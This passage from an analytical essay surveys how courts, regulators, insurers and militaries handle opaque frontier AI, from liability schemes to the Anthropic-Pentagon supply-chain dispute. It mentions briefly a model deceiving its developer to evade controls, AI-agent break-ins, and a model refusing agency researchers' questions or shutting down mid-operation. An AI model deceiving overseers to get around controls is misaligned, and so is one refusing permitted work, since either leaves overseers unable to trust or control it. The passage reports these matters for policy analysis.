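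Compulsory insurance can make customers less careful if the insurer can't observe their precautions, because the insurer pays for most of the harm and the premium stays the same however careful they are. Insurers of frontier models can check that a developer monitors its agents and restricts their permissions, but not whether a model would act against its users in a situation nobody has tested. Developers would have reason to take the precautions that insurers can check, and little reason to take the others.

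Weil and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio both favour compulsory insurance. In Weil's version, the required cover would grow with the model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could not train or deploy the model until an insurer had agreed to cover it. But nobody sells cover for trillions of dollars, so requiring that much would amount to a ban. A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, sketches an alternative with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. CSIS would add a federal backstop to both. Even a $50 billion fund would cover only 1% of the damage in the example. Taxpayers might compensate the remaining victims, but that would give the developer no more reason to prevent the rest of the harm.

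Weil's most distinctive proposal is to charge developers for catastrophes before they happen. When a system causes an accident small enough for its developer to pay for, a court would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that the same conduct risked. Suppose a deployment has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, for which nobody could ever collect damages. The expected uncollectable harm is $5 billion. The small accident happens only one time in ten, so a court would have to award ten times that, or $50 billion, whenever it happened to make the developer bear the full expected cost. A developer worth $400 billion could pay this.

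If the small accident had only a 0.5% chance of happening, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if developers expect few warning accidents. He also warns that they might work hard to prevent small accidents but do little about large ones. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm also reduces the large risk. A court would have to understand the system fairly well to decide that.

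The scheme would also need changes in the law. American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. If legislatures acted before the first accident, developers would know the rules in advance, whereas courts can decide only the cases that reach them.

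### Whether product liability is worth its cost

Economists and lawyers disagree about how much liability improves safety, even for ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to be careful, because accidents drive away customers and regulators enforce safety standards. They found little evidence that lawsuits had made private aircraft, cars or vaccines safer. Many victims also have insurance that pays their bills, while legal and administrative costs come to roughly a dollar for every dollar a victim receives.

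John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought Polinsky and Shavell had too much faith in customers and regulators, and too little evidence that lawsuits don't deter. Lawsuits can also uncover dangers that a manufacturer has hidden from customers and regulators. They also objected to treating liability only as a way to reduce accidents, since it gives injured people a right to hold the company that wronged them to account.

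Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for frontier AI than for cars. They accepted that liability is more useful where market forces and regulation are weak, and buyers of AI often can't judge its safety or don't suffer the harm it causes. Their point about legal costs still applies and may be stronger for AI, because experts would have to argue over a system that none of them fully understands.

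A similar dispute has arisen over AI. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability addresses the central problem directly, by making developers pay for the risks they impose on others. His argument is less persuasive because developers could not pay for the worst of those risks.

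### The suit to stop frontier development

A court can also order a company to stop, regardless of what the company can afford and without waiting for a disaster. In September 2026, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, in a suit over harm to children. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI, asking among other things that it be barred from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

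The broadest request came on 12 November, when Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Such an order would also cover models that a developer never sells, which customers have no chance to refuse.

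The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They cite the recent break-ins by AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". These warnings make the case easier to prove, because the plaintiffs can cite the developers' statements about the danger instead of explaining how a model works.

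Under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms of AI. The Supreme Court of California accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a medical association sued the health insurer Aetna. The nonprofits will probably find it harder to persuade a judge that the risk of a future catastrophe justifies stopping research at five companies that no legislature has forbidden. The judge would also have to decide what evidence of safety would be enough to lift the order, and could not bind developers in China. No ruling had been reported by mid-November, and filing the suit did not itself require any of the companies to stop.

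## Regulators

Unlike courts, which have to wait for a lawsuit, regulators can set conditions before anyone uses a system. For an opaque system, they can demand reasons for its decisions or evidence that it performs well. American lenders have for decades had to give reasons for their decisions, and makers of medical devices have to show evidence of performance, yet both industries use opaque models.

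### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for turning them down. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the Act, confirmed that this requirement applies even when lenders use complex algorithms. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022) explains that a lender may break the law by using a model so complex that the lender can't say why it refused someone.

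By then many lenders were already using such models, so the duty to give reasons had evidently not kept opaque models out of lending. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) notes that neither the lenders nor the developers always knew the reasoning behind an output. Yet Orrick's *CFPB reminds creditors of ECOA adverse action notice requirements* (2022) reports the CFPB's remark that law-abiding companies had long used advanced methods and had given reasons.

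A lender can get reasons out of an opaque model by running it again with different data. Suppose the model gives an applicant a score of 580 and the lender requires 600. The score would be 615 without the applicant's two late payments, 606 with half the debt, and 590 with five more years in the same job. The lender can then write that it refused the loan because of late payments and high debt. This is true, and the applicant can act on it. But the lender has tested only three changes to one application, without examining the model's internal workings. It would not notice if the model lowered scores for late payments only in some postcodes, and it has learned little about how the model would treat an unusual applicant.

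The CFPB warned in a footnote to *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that after-the-fact explanations only approximate the model. Lenders have to be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible if the model is hard to interpret. If the warning had been taken seriously, it could have kept some models out of lending.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, together with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency had decided to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. The Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they no longer have the agency's warning about how they arrive at those reasons.

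Amodei cited this duty as a legal obstacle to using AI for mortgage decisions. It may well discourage lenders from using language models for these decisions, because a model that processes whole documents has no short list of inputs to vary one at a time. The obstacle has been fairly easy to get around for smaller credit models.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law on explanations goes further, at least as written. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight and that the rest was a trade secret.

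An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that it was. The woman went to another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own. The court also noticed that the company's explanation suggested she was creditworthy, though it had actually assessed her as not creditworthy.

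The case then went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court held that a company can't avoid this by pointing to the complexity of its system. Handing over a formula is not enough, because hardly anyone would understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the secret to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

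The judges also suggested that it might be enough for a company to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender can find that out by rerunning its model, as in the example above, so the ruling doesn't force anyone to give up an opaque model or look inside it.

The words "actually applied" make it harder to invent an explanation. In this case the court found the mismatch because it could compare the explanation with the real assessment. With a large neural network, a court could still catch an explanation that contradicts the output, but it would have difficulty catching one that fits the output and misdescribes how the network reached it.

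The right also depends on someone claiming it. More than five years passed between the first judgment and the ruling, and the dispute then went back to the court in Vienna, because the EU court interprets the law but does not decide disputes. The right applies only to decisions that are fully automated and seriously affect the person. A company may therefore be able to avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee really decides.

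### Medical devices that pass on test results

The FDA can clear an AI medical device even if nobody can explain what its network computes. Suppose a manufacturer has a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, and tests it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which are known by specialists to show a bleed. If the program flags 92 of those and 45 of the other 900, it catches 92% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 5% of scans without one. A regulator can judge the program by comparing these rates with those of a radiologist or an older program, much as it approves some drugs without knowing how they work.

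By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices, 1,376 of them (96%) through a streamlined route called 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. This route requires the manufacturer to show that its device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market, which doesn't always take a study on patients. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that Siontis and colleagues examined the public summaries of 903 devices. Almost a quarter of the summaries stated that the manufacturer had done no clinical performance study. The FDA maintains that every device on its list has passed a focused review of safety and effectiveness, including whether the study population was diverse enough for the intended use.

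The FDA has thus cleared many opaque systems based on their performance, some on thin evidence. But it hasn't cleared the kind of model that people worry about most. Its list had grown to 1,614 devices by September 2026, and none used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

Manufacturers may not have applied to clear such models, so their absence from the list doesn't show that the FDA turned them down. But a language model would be much harder to clear. The brain-scan program has one task, a fixed kind of input and an answer that doctors can later confirm. A chatbot might have to advise on any disease in any wording, and no set of 1,000 cases would represent that range. Doctors can still consult a general chatbot that isn't on the list, because the FDA clears products for a stated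 medical purpose and a general chatbot has none.

### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 combines the two approaches. It classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is, for example, to select job applicants, assess credit or help the police, or if it is a safety component of a product such as a machine. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Articles 13 and 14 cover transparency and human oversight.

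Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous, and any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its capacities and limits, guard against trusting it too readily, overrule it, and stop it with a button or something similar.

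A developer could probably meet most of these requirements without explaining its network. It can measure accuracy with tests, and a stop button works even on an opaque system. Overruling individual decisions is harder. A loan officer can switch off a system that refuses everybody, but to overrule one wrong refusal among 200 correct ones, the officer needs some sign that it is wrong. How much transparency is enough for that depends on technical standards, and for most stand-alone systems the provider itself checks whether it has met the requirements.

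These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers had required systems to be sufficiently transparent before anyone had settled what that meant in practice. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the EU wanted the technical standards, guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement began.

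The postponed duties include those for credit assessment and employment. An Austrian rejected by a credit model can still demand an explanation under the GDPR, but until the end of 2027 the provider doesn't have to show that it met the Act's requirements before selling the model. The amendment also strengthened the Act in some ways. It banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

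### State laws for frontier models

No American federal law deals specifically with the safety of frontier models, but three states have passed such laws, starting with California. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model, or to use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

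SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text of the law, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), they must:

- publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- publish a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them
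- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger

The law thus covers internal use, which customers can't see, but the summaries are confidential. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version would have made the assessments public and set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The maximum is instead $1 million, which even the smallest company that counts as a large developer earns in less than a day.

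The developer also writes its own framework. Releasing a model that could help build a biological weapon can break the law if the company promised to hold such models back, but is unlikely to if it promised only to "consider mitigations". The major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted, so the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory and bans misleading the public about it. This could still matter, because a developer under commercial pressure can no longer drop a promise quietly and must publish and justify the change within 30 days.

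The reporting rule is narrower than it sounds. An incident counts as critical if it causes death or injury in certain ways, if it is a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception that an evaluation is meant to provoke doesn't count. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which may well have fallen outside this definition.

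New York passed a similar law in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by independent experts, but the audits and most of the law's other duties do not begin until 2028. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgements, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet has a point, because there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. An auditor can establish whether a developer followed its own framework, but it is harder to establish whether the model is safe.

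Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so developers can't easily avoid them, and the largest haven't tried. Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI called it one of the strongest frontier safety laws in the country, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

### Who can stop a frontier model

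Neither the three state laws nor President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most capable models, and states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or pre-clearance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. The administration finished the details in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On the day of the order, OpenAI called for compulsory testing before release. The Decoder pointed out that such testing would also suit a large, well-funded company, because cheaper Chinese competitors might not pass.

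On 12 June, ten days after signing the voluntary order, the same administration sent Anthropic a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the directive gave no details of the danger.

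Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws without a workaround, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The US export controls lasted about three weeks. Before the government lifted most of them, Anthropic blocked the technique in most cases and promised officials more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter might also block more harmless requests.

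A government can therefore withdraw a frontier model within hours, and the developer will respond. But officials acted because people might misuse the model, not because nobody could explain it or because it had pursued its own aims. A filter that catches one technique is also a small fix. If Anthropic was right about the other models, withdrawing Fable 5 hardly made the public safer.

The legal basis is also shaky. The government used export controls, which regulate goods and technical information that cross borders, but both models stayed on their servers and only their answers crossed borders. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the authority for this as unsettled. The directive also let American employees keep using the models inside the company. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments,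 but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Two bills in Congress would create such a power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have covered that attack, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

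The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. These measures concern the EU market, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that a developer uses only internally in California.

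| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | No, but developers must report the risks |
| Illinois's law | Most duties start in 2028 | No | No |
| US executive order of 2 June | Voluntary | No | No |
| US export controls | Used once, on uncertain authority | Yes, in effect | Only by foreign nationals |
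| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Yes, within the EU | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | In an emergency | In an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes, after a serious incident | Not if the model is unreleased |

### Why large majorities have produced few limits

Most Americans would like more caution than these laws provide. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

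A legislator can't tell from such answers what to forbid. People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their children or extinction, and each worry would need a different law. People who say they are "somewhat concerned" also might not change their vote over AI.

Voters did act on AI in November 2026, however. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. A town can refuse a data centre because it uses local water and electricity, without understanding the models inside, but no comparable local vote can settle how a developer in San Francisco should test a model.

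Congress could settle the question, but it has moved slowly, for reasons that have little to do with opacity. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft in June 2026. It covered so many subjects that as many as eight committees would have had to consider it, so they split it into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a special panel on AI because they want to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

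Supporters of federal rules also disagree about state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build their models. Critics feared that this would remove the only existing rules in exchange for a promise of new ones. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and that a second attempt to override the states also failed. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

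Trump is another obstacle. In September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present. Democrats would therefore need the support of about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

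Illinois governor JB Pritzker blames special interests that profit from having no regulation. Money surely matters, but the largest developers endorsed his own law, so they don't oppose every rule. The frontier laws passed so far require documents, audits and reports, which a company can supply while still releasing models. California's legislature passed the stricter SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Majority support in polls may be enough to pass a transparency law, but a single committee or a veto can block a law that could stop a profitable company.

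### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

International agreements have produced promises but no limits. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 leaders, researchers and company heads, mostly by video. France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Britain and Japan took part but were not among the first signatories, according to the news agency dpa-AFX's *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen*. The US treasury secretary also took part, but the United States did not sign.

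Several companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to publish the known risks of their models, create ways to interrupt the models' operation and let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories also want a public collection of test results and better warnings about serious incidents, including loss of control.

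A shared collection of results could help buyers and insurers, who now rely largely on what each developer chooses to publish. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate", and that China, Google and Meta didn't sign. A developer that signed and then broke its word would lose some credibility, but that risk doesn't apply to developers that never signed.

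Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't compel them to agree, but if they met his deadline, the framework would be ready in November 2027, a few days before the first of the EU's postponed duties takes effect.

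## Armed forces and government agencies as users

If any buyers refused opaque AI systems, armed forces would probably be among them. A government whose soldiers use AI runs many of the risks itself, instead of only deciding, as a regulator, what risks other people may take, because an unpredictable weapon can kill the soldiers who fire it. Armed forces also have engineers, testing ranges and large budgets, so they can judge a product better than most customers.

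### Why commanders want control

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. British investigators partly blamed the software's overly broad criteria for recognising missiles that home in on radar. People had written those criteria, so other people could find and correct them, but a neural network contains no such list of written criteria.

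Enemies also look for inputs that nobody has tested. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes an American trial in which eight marines had to approach an AI detection system unnoticed. Engineers had trained the system on marines walking. Two marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

Commanders are also responsible for what their weapons do. The laws of war require them to distinguish soldiers from civilians, which they can't do with a weapon if they don't know what it will attack. These are all reasons to want weapons they can predict and control. An explanation of how a weapon works matters to a commander mainly because it helps with that, and an officer who has seen a missile hit the right target in hundreds of realistic trials may not ask for one.

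### American rules for weapons and civilian agencies

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, but a weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and stop or ask for instructions if it can't. Senior officials must approve many weapons that select and attack targets on their own, first before development and again before use. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

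The revised directive also refers to the Department's ethical principles for AI, which say staff should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An opaque weapon could probably meet these principles if it did well in tests and had a reliable off switch, since "appropriate" doesn't specify how much staff must understand.

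In April 2025, the White House budget office set conditions for civilian agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, make sure people can intervene and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any system that fell short, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver. The memorandum explicitly allows an agency that can't see a model's code or data to test it from outside, by sending it questions and observing the answers. It doesn't apply to national security systems.

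The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged the limits of such testing. It said that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict, and that advanced AI can therefore be challenging to use in defence, national security and other fields where lives are at stake. Amodei makes a similar argument about banks and safety-critical businesses, but the government can pay for the research itself. The plan proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. But it didn't propose that the armed forces wait for the results, and it called for them to adopt AI faster.

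### The strategy of January 2026

Less than six months later, on 9 January, the Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, issued a strategy for speeding up. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth didn't define alignment, and the sentence comes in a passage about the speed of adoption, so he may partly have meant agreement within the bureaucracy. But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, took "alignment" to mean that AI systems pursue the objectives people intend. The US Navy later applied the same trade-off to its AI systems, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy wants to run language models and agents on warships even when an enemy has cut the ships' communications, which would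 prevent anyone on shore from correcting or stopping the AI.

Hegseth's main orders were to:

- start seven projects, including one that develops AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks, and another that gives three million staff access to leading models
- make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and treat this as a primary criterion when buying models
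- set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not laid down in a statute
- put the words "any lawful use" into all contracts for AI services within 180 days

The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. Directive 3000.09 is Department policy, not a statute, so the board's power seems broad enough to cover it. Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the measures in the public text don't include how often it fails.

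The Department does still care about failure. Projects can lose their funding if they do badly on these measures, and soldiers will presumably stop using a system that keeps getting things wrong. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a fast targeting system with many false alarms is a liability. Field trials should reveal frequent false alarms, but they are much less likely to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses or only when an enemy does something new.

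Hegseth's reasoning has some force, because delay can also lead to deaths if an enemy fields better systems first. But the enemy can reason the same way, and if both sides act on it, both will have less tested weapons and perhaps neither will gain an advantage.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but still forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

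Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. Amodei told the Department that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The developer was telling the customer that its product wasn't ready, and the customer wanted to decide that for itself. People who expect a demand for safety imagine the reverse, with a cautious customer putting pressure on a developer.

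The Department argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, leaving the Department with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January raid in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

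On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats implied both that Claude was dangerous and that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

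Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed:

| | Law from 2010 | Law from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Risk the law covers, as the court read it | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation that could deny the product's function, whatever the motive |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

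In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Department had deployed it. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining objection was that it distrusted Anthropic. Lin ruled that the Department had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government.

The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department can't use an old version forever. The Department had also shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges worried about "overly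 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not restrictions that a supplier states openly in its contract.

The second designation therefore still stands. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

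### What the Department was refusing

The Department refused Claude because it wanted more control over the supplier, not the model, and it switched to models that are just as opaque. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models by September. Michael said that soldiers preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, but he didn't say whether anyone could explain these models any better.

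The two restrictions may not fully explain the dispute. OpenAI says that its own contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact wording of the contracts may matter, or the question of who decides whether a use is allowed. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

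Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that its ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, because any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes might lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If they are right, a powerful customer would be making safety more expensive. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It could evidently afford the loss, since investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public on 19 November, but a smaller developer might have given in.

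The government also found it hard to do without Claude. The armed forces used it in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Within weeks of the designation, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws.

### China, Britain and Poland

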